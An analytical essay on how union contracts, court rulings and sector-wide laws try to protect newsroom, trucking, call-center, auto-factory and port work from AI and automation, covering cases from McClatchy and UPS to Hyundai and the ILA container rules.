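Several large newsroom cuts in 2025 and 2026 followed falls in traffic or revenue. Business Insider, which the German company Axel Springer owns along with Politico, laid off about 21 percent of its staff in May 2025. Its chief executive, Barbara Peng, said the company had to withstand "extreme traffic drops outside of our control". The Washington Post cut about a third of its staff in February 2026. Its executive editor, Matt Murray, told employees that traffic from search had fallen by nearly half in three years. The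 Post had also lost many subscribers after deciding not to endorse a presidential candidate in 2024.

McClatchy's cuts came right after its unions had won AI terms. Journalists at the Idaho Statesman ratified a contract in mid-2026 after a year of bargaining and a one-day strike (Luchetta, 2026, *After yearlong union bargaining, Idaho Statesman news team reaches deal*). The contract prevents the company from replacing staff with AI. About ten weeks later, McClatchy laid off 10 of the paper's 18 reporters and three of its four editors. Across 17 publications, it laid off more than 90 union members, about 40 percent of its unionized workers, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). Nobody seems to have published the number of cuts at the nonunion papers, so it is impossible to say whether the contracts saved any jobs.

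*McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026) reports that management told staff consumer revenue had declined 41 percent while spending on local news had stayed flat. But when the Idaho union formally asked for information, the company said that inability to pay wages was not the reason for the layoffs. The two statements are compatible, since a company can afford a reporter and still judge that the reporter doesn't bring in enough money. There may also be a legal reason for the second statement, because an American employer that claims in bargaining that it can't afford to pay can be required to show the union its financial records.

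These causes mostly fall outside the clauses on AI layoffs. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the Sacramento Bee, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* that her contract bars layoffs that AI leads to "directly", which leaves a lot of room for layoffs it causes indirectly. If a paper loses half its readers to Google's AI and then lays off a reporter, the paper's own use of AI hasn't replaced anyone. The union in Idaho says it will go to arbitration if McClatchy uses AI to do the work of the people it laid off.

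Employers can also avoid these clauses by offering buyouts. In April 2026, the union at the Associated Press said that more than 120 people had received buyout offers as the agency planned to focus more on AI and video. The union's agreement forbids using AI to displace staff, but someone who accepts a buyout has agreed to leave.

Employers less often say openly that they cut jobs because AI now does the work. In 2023 G/O Media laid off the four people who ran Gizmodo en Español and replaced them with AI translations, a month after its chief executive said the company would not replace staff with AI, according to Poynter (2023). The union's contract predated ChatGPT and had no AI terms. About two-thirds of the media managers the Reuters Institute surveyed for its 2026 forecasts said AI had not led them to cut any jobs. But managers have reasons to avoid attributing cuts to AI, and the question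 doesn't cover jobs lost because of other companies' AI.

### Speed or accuracy

Publishers say they need to move faster than contracts allow. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that after the arbitration ruling, Politico's chief executive and editor in chief told staff that "we must adapt quickly" and named new competitors, including OpenAI's Atlas browser and the news app Particle. Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, told Columbia Journalism Review that it was too soon to make commitments in a multiyear contract.

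A 60-day wait is a weak example of this problem because it is short compared with the time it takes to build a product, and Politico could have bargained while testing Report-Builder. The publishers' case is stronger against a broad human-oversight clause. If readers want immediate answers, a publisher may need its own chatbot to keep them. USA TODAY Co. has put a chatbot called DeeperDive on its newspapers' sites. Its contracts did not stop it, but union journalists at two Ohio papers said that for 14 days, starting on October 28, 2026, they would withhold their names from stories featuring the chatbot (The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026)).

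Unions reply that news organizations sell accuracy. The NewsGuild built its News Not Slop campaign, launched in December 2025, around this idea. The campaign asks readers to support a rule that AI should assist journalists but not create original work, and that journalists should have the final say over what a publication prints. Schleuss also argues that publishers should back human reporting and avoid a technology the public dislikes (Tameez (2026), in *How the U.S.’s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught*).

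In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to news questions. The journalists found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and a major accuracy problem in 20 percent. But the models tested are now well over a year old, and newer ones are probably better.

Accuracy also earns money only if customers notice it and will pay for it. The unions' argument is convincing for Politico Pro, because a lobbyist who misinforms a client about a bill may lose that client, but it is less convincing for free weather articles. In the Pew study, people stopped browsing after 26 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one. Many of those who stopped after seeing a summary presumably thought it was good enough.

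Original reporting seems a safer advantage than accuracy, because a chatbot can't summarize a council meeting that nobody has covered. Politico's executives told staff much the same. McClatchy's vice president of local news also said the company was investing in journalism that is "difficult to replicate", yet it laid off the reporters who covered city hall in Miami and Tacoma.

### Whether a newsroom clause could reach search engines and chatbots

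No newsroom contract binds Google or OpenAI, and the only obvious way to affect them through one is to restrict the reporting they use. Like the musicians who stopped recording in 1942, journalists could try to withhold their work, in their case by asking for a union veto over its sale to AI companies. On a small scale, workers at the podcast *Snap Judgment* have already won protections against the transfer of their work to AI models, according to CWA.

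A veto would be much weaker than the musicians' ban. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a chatbot can often get the same news from another publisher. AI companies have already collected a great deal of journalism without a license. In 2025, a publisher that wanted to keep its text out of Google's AI summaries also had to accept worse display in ordinary search results. The veto would matter mainly for exclusive reporting, and only if many publishers withheld it together.

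Publishers may not want to withhold their journalism from AI companies. Axel Springer, which owns Politico, agreed in December 2023 to license its journalism to OpenAI for use in ChatGPT, so it is helping to supply one of the competitors that Politico's managers worry about.

The newsroom union at The New York Times has asked for a share of licensing revenue instead. Amazon reportedly pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year for AI uses of its content. In France, *Le Monde* gives its journalists a quarter of such revenue. If the Times union won the same share and divided it among roughly 1,500 members, each would get about $3,300 to $4,200 a year. That would be a bonus for members, but the money would not pay for many reporters if the paper's own revenue fell.

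## Driverless vehicles and automated call centers

A driverless taxi company doesn't need taxi drivers the way AI companies still need reporters to find out what happened at a council meeting. A union therefore can't withhold its members' work from the company, which also has no drivers to organize. Call center workers face similar competition from software that answers the phone. Hyundai's workers in South Korea are in a stronger position, at least for now, because Hyundai wants robots but can't yet build its cars without its workers.

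### The Teamsters' contract with UPS

In 2023, the International Brotherhood of Teamsters negotiated a five-year contract for about 340,000 UPS workers. Sean O'Brien, the union's president, complained that "very loose language" in the previous contract had let the company introduce technology without negotiating, according to FreightWaves' *UPS must negotiate with Teamsters before introducing new technologies*. The union had cause to worry because UPS had bought a stake in TuSimple, a self-driving truck company, in 2019 and had it haul freight in Arizona.

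According to the Teamsters' summary (2023), the new clause prevents UPS from introducing drones, driverless vehicles or platooning (trucks following each other closely under linked controls) without bargaining first. UPS must also meet the union at least 45 days before any proposed change in technology. CFO Dive reports that the period is six months for drones, platooning and driverless delivery vehicles. On either account, UPS must give notice and bargain but doesn't need the union's consent.

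The Transport Workers Union says its contract with the public transit agency in Columbus, Ohio, goes further and gives the union a veto over driverless buses. The agency can accept a veto more easily than UPS could, because no other company runs a competing bus network in the city. But its passengers can switch to driverless taxis if the fares are low enough.

The UPS clause has not yet come up for renewal, since the contract runs until July 31, 2028. It is also hard to say whether UPS would obey the clause, because the company has not tried to put driverless vehicles on its regular routes.

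Driverless vehicles did not cause the decline in labor agreement coverage. Amazon overtook UPS in American home deliveries in 2022, using human drivers who work for contractors. The Teamsters have been trying to organize those drivers.

UPS also cut about 48,000 jobs in 2025 and planned to cut up to 30,000 more in 2026, mainly because it chose to carry fewer packages for Amazon. When it offered drivers buyouts, the union went to court. Under a settlement in April 2026, UPS limited the buyouts to 7,500 drivers and promised no further severance program until the contract expires, according to Bloomberg Law's *UPS Agrees to Cap Driver Buyout Offers in Teamsters Settlement* (2026). The protected workers are therefore faring worse on the fourth measure of durability, for reasons the clause on driverless vehicles was not meant to address.

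### Driverless fleets outside the contracts

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, said in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. If a full-time driver gives 100 rides a week, that is the work of about 4,000 drivers.

Few of those 4,000 would have had a union contract. Waymo competes mostly with Uber and Lyft, whose drivers have only recently gained a way to bargain collectively in Massachusetts and California. Waymo's growth is therefore poor evidence that a company can undo a labor agreement that doesn't bind it, although it shows how quickly a company can expand without hiring drivers. Waymo still needs people to clean and charge its cars and retrieve stranded ones. A union could organize these workers, but there are far fewer of them than the drivers the cars replace, and they do different work.

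Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. By August 2026 the technology was moving from testing to deployment. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) described public wariness and lawsuits in response.

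Long highway routes are the natural place to start using driverless trucks, since they don't involve finding addresses or carrying packages to the door. At UPS, that would threaten the feeder drivers, who move trailers between sorting centers, well before the drivers who deliver to homes. The savings could be large, because drivers' pay and benefits account for roughly 40 percent of the cost of running a truck in the United States, according to the American Transportation Research Institute. A driverless truck can also keep going past the 11 hours a human is allowed to drive before a long rest.

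### Bills that require a human operator

Nothing the Teamsters negotiate with UPS binds Waymo or Aurora, so the union asked lawmakers to require a person in the vehicle. Such a law would set a staffing minimum for every firm, including firms with no union. It would also remove most of the reason to buy a driverless truck, because the owner would still have to pay someone to ride in it.

The union came closest in California. In 2023 the legislature passed a bill by large majorities that would have required a trained human operator in self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that state agencies already had enough authority over the trucks. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

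California then moved the other way, opening its roads to tests of heavy driverless trucks in April 2026 and giving Kodiak the first permit in August, according to Herger (2026), in *US Drivers’ Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*. The new rules let companies seek permits to deploy the trucks as well as test them, CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* reports. The state's Teamsters sued on August 5. The dispute will pass to the next governor, who takes office in January 2027, notes DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*.

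| Place | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2023 | Human operator in heavy self-driving trucks | Passed, then vetoed |
| California, 2024 | Similar bill | Passed, then vetoed |
| Kentucky, 2024 | Legalized driverless vehicles, with a human operator in the heaviest trucks until July 31, 2026 | Became law over the governor's veto |
| New York, 2026 | Governor's proposal to allow driverless taxis outside New York City | Withdrawn in February |
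| California, 2026 | Permits for heavy driverless trucks | In force; Teamsters suing |

Unions have had more success where a state must act before driverless vehicles can operate. In New York they only had to persuade legislators not to change the law. In California they needed a new law, and the governor twice vetoed their bills. Kentucky's rule, a concession in a law the Teamsters opposed, protected drivers for about two years.

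The California Teamsters union says the new rules on self-driving trucks could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). This looks like an upper limit at best. California has only about 200,000 heavy-truck drivers, so the figure must include many other workers, and "eventually" could mean a few years or a few decades.

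R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) criticizes the lawsuit, arguing that the Teamsters adapted to earlier changes in transportation but have now become obstructionist. The union, named for people who drove teams of horses, did accept the motor truck. But every motor truck needed a driver, who could be a former teamster. A driverless truck offers the union's members no equivalent job, or at most one job watching over many trucks.

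### Call centers and the companies that hire them

Customers rarely leave Verizon because its chatbot annoys them. Verizon itself can threaten its call center workers' jobs by sending their calls to a contractor in Manila or to a software vendor. In the erosion argument, outside firms take customers from the covered employer. Here they sell their services to that employer, so its union can lose most of its work even if the employer loses no sales.

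The Communications Workers of America (CWA), which represents workers at AT&T and Verizon, negotiated for years over where the companies' calls are answered. After a 45-day strike in 2016, Verizon promised 1,300 new call center jobs on the East Coast. In 2017 AT&T agreed to hire 3,000 people in five southwestern states for work it had been giving to contractors, many of them overseas. Both promises were a sensible response to offshoring because they specified the number of jobs and their location.

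A rule about location protects jobs much less against software. Suppose a phone company gets 10 million calls a year, and its contract says that union call centers must handle 80 percent of the calls that reach a person. The union's members answer 8 million. If software then handles half of all calls, they answer 4 million, and the company has still obeyed the contract. A promise of a fixed number of jobs protects workers better, because it doesn't depend on how many calls remain. But it costs the company more as the software improves, which gives the company more reason to get rid of it at the next renewal.

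Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, expects AI to automate much of the company's customer service, according to Fortune's *Verizon CEO Dan Schulman says AI will automate much of its customer* (2026). He also expects to bring some jobs back to the United States. Both could happen, because if software takes the routine calls and only the difficult ones reach a person, the company needs fewer people and an overseas contractor's lower wages matter less to its total costs. Members of an American union could then take over calls once handled in Manila and still have less work overall.

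In July 2026, Verizon announced that it would lay off about 3,000 store employees and transfer 274 stores to independent operators (Stan, 2026, *Verizon cuts 3,000 retail jobs as AI replaces customer service*). The headline attributes the cuts to AI, but the transferred stores will still need staff, who will work for the new operators, probably without a union contract. CWA had organized only a few of Verizon's wireless stores anyway.

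It is too early to judge how well these contracts protect work from software. The best test would compare CWA's members with non-union call center workers. CWA has also backed a federal bill, introduced in 2025, that would require companies to disclose their use of AI and let callers ask for a person in the United States.

### Hyundai's union and the humanoid robots

In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group announced plans for Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. Boston Dynamics (2026) said Atlas would start work at the group's plant in Georgia by 2028 and spread to other countries by 2030. Hyundai's South Korean union said that "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without the union's agreement.

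Cost helps explain the union's concern. The Korea Times' *‘Yellow envelope law' meets age of robot workers* (2026) reports that analysts put the cost of maintaining an Atlas robot at about 14 million won ($9,700) a year, against 130 million won (about $90,000) for a human employee. The comparison leaves out the robot's price and assumes that one robot can do one person's job. But the robot could also run nearly 24 hours a day, which would cover more than one shift.

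A new South Korean law helped the union by allowing bargaining and strikes over management decisions that significantly affect working conditions. Labor experts told the newspaper that large automation projects clearly qualify. In the United States, by contrast, the Teamsters can strike UPS but have no members at Waymo who could strike.

More than 86 percent of Hyundai's roughly 40,000 union members voted in June to authorize a strike. Their demands included "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" and bonuses equal to 30 percent of the previous year's net profit, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. Partial strikes began in July, and on August 21 the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) puts lost production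 at about 55,200 vehicles, worth more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion).

It isn't clear how much of the dispute was about robots. *Hyundai workers strike after talks collapse over pay and factory robots* (Gilbert, 2026) gives robots and pay equal prominence. But *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026), a Korean report on the settlement, lists the disputed issues as pay, bonuses, retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, and doesn't mention robots.

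The Hyundai Motor settlement gave the union no veto. The two sides agreed that robotics and "physical AI" (AI that controls machines) are unavoidable for the company's survival, and that they would share information and respond jointly, according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026). Hyundai will also hire 500 production workers, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) reports a view of the deal as a trade between the speed of automation and job security.

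That seems generous to the union. The announced terms set no limit on speed, and 500 jobs are few for a company this size. A workforce of 40,000 whose members stay for 40 years loses about 1,000 people a year to retirement. The new hires would replace only a quarter of those who retire over 2027 and 2028, unless Hyundai recruits others. The company could introduce many robots without dismissing anyone, as the West Coast docks did with containers. Members approved the deal with 61.55 percent of the vote, or slightly less than half of the whole membership.

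The argument for giving way was that competitors were moving ahead. Korea JoongAng Daily's *이미 짐 나르는 테슬라 옵티머스, 현대차 공장 문턱도 못 넘은 아틀라스* (2026) reported that Tesla, which has no company-wide union, was testing its Optimus robot at its Texas factory, and that a humanoid robot had worked at a BMW plant for 11 months. The BMW robot handled 90,000 parts while the plant built 30,000 cars, or three parts per car, so such a robot doesn't yet give a rival much of an advantage.

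The newspaper also argued that strong European unions had not hindered humanoid robots. Its examples support this only weakly, since the BMW plant is in South Carolina and Mercedes-Benz was running its test in Hungary. The carmakers may have chosen those places for reasons unrelated to unions, but neither test shows what a German union would accept in Germany.

Hyundai's own plant in Georgia looks like the more serious outside competitor, because the Korean agreement doesn't apply to the plant and a strike in Ulsan can't shut it down. Hyundai can learn to use Atlas in Georgia, then show the Korean union a working robot and evidence of its savings. Long strikes in Korea may even encourage the company to build more of its cars abroad. Ford did much the same when it combined its skilled trades at a new plant.

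Pay is the only measure that can be judged now. Monthly base pay rose by 100,000 won, plus bonuses. But many workers depend on overtime, so robots could reduce their take-home pay without eliminating any jobs. By July the two sides were discussing a change from hourly pay to a monthly salary, which Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026) linked to this problem.

The 2027 talks will be the first test of the promise to share information, before any robot is due on a Korean production line. The agreement's coverage will take longer to judge, because if Georgia builds a growing share of Hyundai's cars after 2028, American tariffs could explain the shift as well as Atlas robots could. Tariffs had already contributed to a 30.8 percent fall in the company's operating profit in the first quarter of 2026.

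## What American law lets a union and an employer agree about other firms

American law forbids most agreements in which an employer promises a union not to do business with another firm, with a large exception for clauses that protect the work of the employer's own staff. Such promises would let a union put pressure on firms it has not organized, through their customers or suppliers. Actors, for example, could ask a studio not to buy AI-made footage, and journalists could ask a publisher not to supply material to a chatbot.

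### Section 8(e) and the carpenters' doors

Section 8(e) of the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on private-sector bargaining, bars a union and an employer from agreeing that the employer will stop handling another firm's products or "cease doing business with any other person", and makes any such agreement void. Congress added the section in 1959, largely because of the Teamsters, whose contracts often let trucking companies' workers refuse to handle "hot cargo", meaning goods from a firm the union was in dispute with. A manufacturer could be left with no trucking company willing to collect its products until it gave in to the union. A companion section, 8(b)(4)(B), forbids a union from coercing one employer to stop doing business with another.

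Congress made exceptions for construction sites and the clothing industry, where manufacturers passed work down a chain of contractors to sweatshops. Film production also runs through chains of contractors but has no such exception.

A literal reading of section 8(e) would void many ordinary job protections. An employer that promises not to contract out its cleaning, for example, has agreed not to do business with cleaning companies. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Woodwork Manufacturers Association v. National Labor Relations Board* (1967). Carpenters in Philadelphia had a contract that let them refuse to handle doors a factory had already cut and fitted. Frouge, a contractor with 3,600 doors to hang in a housing project, ordered factory-cut doors anyway. The union told its members not to hang them, and Frouge switched to blank doors, which its carpenters cut on site.

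A factory machine could finish a door in eight minutes, and hanging it took a few minutes more. A carpenter needed over an hour to do the same work by hand. So on this one project, the clause preserved more than 3,000 hours of carpenters' work.

The door manufacturers argued that the clause was a boycott of their products. The Court ruled for the union, reasoning that Congress had wanted to protect neutral firms from other people's disputes and had not meant to stop workers from bargaining over their own jobs. Its test is whether the agreement concerns the employer's relations with its own staff or is meant to achieve something elsewhere. Lawyers call this exception work preservation. Under later cases, a clause qualifies if it meets two conditions:

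- its purpose is to preserve work that the union's members have traditionally done;
- the employer has the power to give them that work.

The same carpenters ran into both limits. Another sentence in their contract banned woodwork without their union's label. The National Labor Relations Board struck that sentence down, and the union did not appeal. Unlike the rule the Court upheld, the label rule depended on who made a door rather than what had already been done to it. The carpenters also refused to hang factory-cut doors for three other contractors, whose customers had specified them. The Board found this refusal illegal because those contractors could not choose the doors, so the refusal put pressure on the customers instead. In 1977 the U.S. Supreme Court approved this control test in a case about pipefitters.

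A clause that restricts only the employer's own use of AI should raise little legal difficulty. Under the clerical work article of USMX's Atlantic and Gulf port contract, employers "shall not use automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" for clerical functions. But the next sentence refers any technology that affects clerks' traditional duties to the joint committee that reviews new equipment, so an employer could argue that the committee may approve technology that the ban covers.

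### The Rules on Containers

In 1969, after a 57-day strike described in a court opinion on Justia, the ILA and New York's port employers agreed on the Rules on Containers. The rules brought back to the piers some of the cargo handling that containers had moved elsewhere.

The rules covered containers that shipping carriers owned or leased. If such a container would otherwise have been packed or unpacked within 50 miles of the port, ILA members had to do that work at the pier. The zone grew out of early grievances in New York, which were settled by measuring 50 miles from Columbus Circle in Manhattan. The main exemptions were for cargo owners that used their own employees and for goods that would stay in a warehouse for at least 30 days. A carrier owed $1,000 for each container it let through in violation of the rules.

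About 80 percent of containers still crossed the piers unopened. Longshoremen packed or unpacked the other 20 percent, even when someone inland had to do the same work again.

The rules hurt three kinds of firm. Consolidators, which combine small shipments into full containers, could no longer get containers from the carriers. Truckers, who often reloaded cargo near the port to make its weight legal and safe for a long trip, now faced a second round of handling, as did warehouses that stored goods briefly. The rules also hurt these firms' customers. A large manufacturer could have its own staff fill a container and send it straight to the ship, but a small company that relied on a consolidator faced delays, higher costs and a greater risk of theft or damage, according to the complaint as summarized by the D.C. Circuit (1982).

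The Labor Board first held the rules illegal because ILA members had never packed containers away from the pier. In *NLRB v. Int'l Longshoremen's Assn* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Board had defined the work wrongly. It said the Board should have started with what longshoremen did before containers arrived, then asked how that related to the work the rules gave them. Under the Board's approach, almost any technology that moved a job to another building would have ended the union's claim to it.

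The Board then accepted most of the rules but rejected them for the truckers and some of the warehouses, which had handled cargo near the port long before containers. In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rules for those firms too, by 6–3. It said that the effect on workers outside the union, "no matter how severe", was irrelevant as long as the union's purpose was to preserve its members' work. It also said that a union may preserve work that a new technology has made unnecessary.

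Both points would help a union defend an AI clause. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, warned that such an agreement "may put the third party out of business before it ever begins". That could happen to an AI company if all its likely customers had promised a union not to use its product. Rehnquist also thought the longshoremen were taking over work that truckers and warehouses had always done.

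The victory saved much less work than first seemed likely. Legal challenges kept the parties from enforcing the rules consistently until 1983. Meanwhile, shippers and freight companies complained to the Federal Maritime Commission, which ordered the carriers to stop applying the rules because the rules discriminated among shippers. A federal appeals court upheld the order in August 1988. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (1988) explains that labor law allowed the parties to bargain over the rules but did not excuse the carriers from shipping law.

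The current port contract keeps the Rules on Containers in effect until 2030, but its reprint of them leaves out the first two, which set up the 50-mile zone. The commission's order is the likely reason. The reprint still includes the container royalties, the $1,000 penalty and a rule against storing containers elsewhere to avoid using ILA members. Most of the work the rules were written to protect appears to have gone. In another article of the contract, the two sides agree that "any chance of reacquiring the work" of packing and unpacking containers would require productive workers at locally competitive pay, without restrictive rules.

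### Binding the buyer of a truck chassis

The port contract can also create duties for companies that have never bargained with the ILA, such as a leasing company that buys equipment from a covered carrier. Carriers have been selling their chassis, the wheeled frames on which trucks pull containers. A carrier may sell them only if the buyer promises that, until September 30, 2030, it will keep using the ILA-represented mechanics who already maintain them. A buyer that resells the chassis before then must get the same promise from the next owner. The buyer must also agree in advance that a court may order it to comply, and the carrier must show the union that the sale contract includes these terms.

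This clause's legality is less clear. In its favor, the mechanics already do the work, and the carrier controls whether to sell. But the clause stops the carrier from dealing with buyers who refuse its terms, and it determines whom another company will use for repairs. In 1973 a federal appeals court in New York struck down a similar clause in a seamen's contract, under which shipowners could sell a ship only to a buyer that would keep the union's crew. The chassis clause is narrower, since it covers specific repair work and ends on a fixed date, but a buyer would still have a serious argument that it is illegal.

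### The Leatherman Terminal

At the port of Charleston, South Carolina, nonunion state employees have traditionally operated the cranes that load ships, while ILA members do the other longshore work. In 2020 the state's port authority announced that its new Leatherman Terminal would work the same way. Two carriers bound by the port contract sent ships there in 2021. The ILA sued them and USMX for damages, arguing that the contract reserved loading and unloading for ILA members.

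The state and USMX complained to the Labor Board, arguing that the lawsuit was really meant to make carriers avoid the terminal until the state changed who ran its cranes. The case depended on how to define the work. An administrative law judge defined it as operating the cranes at Leatherman, which ILA members had never done, and so concluded that the union was trying to acquire work it had never had.

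The Board disagreed by 2–1 in December 2022. The ILA represents a single bargaining unit from Maine to Texas, so the Board defined the work as loading and unloading along the whole coast. Each ship that called at Leatherman could then take work from ILA members at another port. The carriers could not choose Charleston's crane operators, but the Board found that they had enough control over the work because they could send their ships elsewhere. A divided appeals court upheld the decision in July 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (2024), which defended it. The dissenting judge objected that the carriers had no say over who operated the cranes in Charleston.

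The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on February 20, 2024. South Carolina Public Radio (2024) reported that ILA members would therefore operate Leatherman's cranes and could do the same at any new terminal in Georgia or the Carolinas. The courts decided only that the union's lawsuit was not an illegal boycott, not whether the carriers had broken the contract. The current contract leaves existing arrangements in place and gives the work at any new terminal to ILA members.

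The National Right to Work Foundation, which campaigns against union power, said the ruling could put 270 nonunion state employees out of work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its summary of *South Carolina State Ports Authority v. NLRB*, asks whether the exception should apply when no union jobs are in danger. That objection seems overstated, because cargo unloaded in Charleston can't also be unloaded in Savannah. But nobody seems to have shown how many hours of work Leatherman took from ILA members elsewhere.

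The stronger objection is that the Board's idea of control is too broad. Any customer can take its business to another supplier, so by the Board's reasoning a studio could be said to control the work of every effects company it hires. Unions have reason to be cautious about relying on the decision, because the appeals court accepted the Board's reading of the law as rational without deciding whether it was the best one. In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, so another court might draw the line more narrowly. A Board with different members might also narrow it.

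### Where antitrust law takes over

*National Woodwork* left open whether a work preservation clause could violate antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. The question matters because a company that wins an antitrust case can collect three times its losses. Labor agreements are partly exempt, since any union wage scale reduces competition over pay. Three Supreme Court cases set limits on the exemption.

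In *Allen Bradley* (1945), electrical contractors in New York City agreed to buy equipment only from local manufacturers, and the manufacturers agreed to sell in the city only to contractors that employed members of one union local. The union's members enforced this by threatening to boycott equipment from elsewhere. The Court said the union might have been immune from antitrust law if it had acted alone, but it lost that protection by helping businesses create a monopoly.

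In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company alleged that the miners' union had agreed with large operators to stop resisting machines in return for higher wages. The union had allegedly also agreed to demand those wages from small mines, including ones that couldn't afford the machines. The Supreme Court held that a union may decide for itself to seek the same wage from every employer, but loses its antitrust exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose that wage on others.

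The distinction matters even though the small mine faces the same demand either way. A union acting alone can accept less from a struggling employer, but one that has made a promise to the large operators can't. The promise also gives the large operators a way to raise their competitors' costs. Under *Pennington*, a union can still keep employers from competing on wages, but it has to bargain with each employer or group of employers independently.

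In *Connell* (1975), a plumbers' local in Dallas picketed a building contractor to make it hire only plumbing and mechanical subcontractors that had signed with the local. The local did not want to represent the contractor's own employees. The contractor agreed, then sued. The Court held 5–4 that the agreement was not exempt from antitrust law. The agreement would have shut nonunion firms out of the market even if they charged less because they were more efficient, and the union had no bargaining relationship with the contractor to justify that. The construction exception in section 8(e) did not protect the agreement either, because the union lacked that relationship.

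### Three possible AI clauses

These cases concerned doors, cargo, coal and plumbing, so applying them to AI requires some inference.

| Possible clause | Settled rule | Inference about the clause |
|---|---|---|
| A studio promises not to buy AI-made footage from contractors without a union agreement | Outside the special exceptions, an employer can't agree to avoid a supplier because it is nonunion | Void as worded, but a narrower version could survive |
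| A publisher promises not to license articles to a chatbot maker | A promise not to deal with another firm is void unless it preserves the employees' own work | Probably void |
| Unions and studios agree to press the same AI terms on independent producers | A union can't agree with some employers on the wages it will impose on others | Very probably not exempt from antitrust law |

**AI-made footage.** The first clause is like the carpenters' label rule because it depends on the contractor's union status. The studio could instead promise that its covered actors will play the human roles in any footage it orders. That promise is closer to the one in the factory-cut doors case, and under the 1985 decision it wouldn't matter that AI had made the acting unnecessary or that some AI companies would lose all their business. But the actors' union could protect only its members' own work, and an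 AI-generated shot of a building collapsing mainly replaces the work of effects artists, whom the actors' contract doesn't cover.

The control test also makes it easier for a union to restrict footage the studio orders than a finished film it buys, because nobody can reassign the acting in a film that already exists. The union could cite Leatherman and argue that the studio might spend the money on a film with actors instead, but a court could easily reject that argument.

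The union might do better with a rule about cost. Courts have generally allowed clauses that let an employer contract out work only to firms that match union pay and conditions, because such clauses remove the employer's reason to send the work away. A studio could perhaps agree to buy synthetic performances only if they cost it as much as its own actors. This would extend a cost-parity clause to the studio's suppliers, although a rule about matching pay is hard to apply to a supplier that employs no actors.

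A publisher's promise not to license articles to OpenAI for its chatbot is, on its face, an agreement not to do business with another firm. The journalists' best precedent is the Rules on Containers, under which carriers refused to supply containers to consolidators. But that refusal returned packing work to the pier, whereas withholding articles returns no particular task to the newsroom, and the staff benefit only if some readers come back to the publication.

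The union would have a stronger case if the publisher were hiring an AI company to write summaries for the publisher's own website. Those summaries could replace work that the publisher's journalists do and that it could assign to them. An agreement to share licensing revenue with journalists, as *Le Monde* does, is safer still because it doesn't stop the publisher from dealing with anyone.

A publisher acting alone can usually refuse to sell to an AI company. Refusing would have much more effect if many publishers did it together, but competing publishers that agree to boycott a customer risk an antitrust suit, and *Allen Bradley* suggests that a union's participation would not protect them.

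**The same terms for independent producers.** The third clause is very close to the agreement in *Pennington*. A union could argue that consent rules and limits on synthetic performers are different because that case was about wages. That argument seems weak, since AI terms can also raise a small producer's costs. The union may still draft a standard AI article and ask every producer to sign it. An independent producer that objected would need evidence that the union had agreed with the studios to make those demands, because the union could make identical demands as its own policy.

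SAG-AFTRA now offers easier terms to low-budget films and microdramas, which has helped it sign producers that might otherwise have stayed nonunion. If it had promised the large studios that it would demand the same terms from every other producer, it would have had to give up those contracts or break its promise.

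## Rules that bind a whole sector

American law stops a union and the large studios from agreeing to press the same AI terms on independent producers, but a government can impose such terms itself. European countries often apply a sector's collective agreement to employers that never signed it. American states can set standards for an industry through an appointed board. Lawmakers can also write parts of a contract into general law or make them a condition of a subsidy. A restriction should be easier to sustain when it covers more firms, because customers have fewer uncovered firms to turn to.

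### Extension in Europe

In France, unions and employers' associations negotiate an agreement for an industry, and the labor ministry can then issue an order applying it to every employer in that industry. In Spain, the Workers' Statute makes a sector agreement binding on all employers within its scope without such an order, provided that the organizations that negotiated it represent enough of the sector. The labor ministry registers the agreement and publishes it in the official gazette, the BOE. For example, the Spanish Banking Association signed the *XXIV Convenio colectivo del sector de la banca* (BOE, 2021) with three unions.

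Collective agreements therefore cover far more people than belong to unions. In 2023/24, 15 percent of employees in the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries belonged to a union, while agreements covered 33.6 percent, according to OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. Both figures have fallen since 1985, when they were 30 and 47 percent. Coverage also varies widely by country. In 2018, agreements covered 98 to 100 percent of workers in France and Italy, and less than 20 percent in the United States and Japan, according to OECD's *Collective bargaining*.

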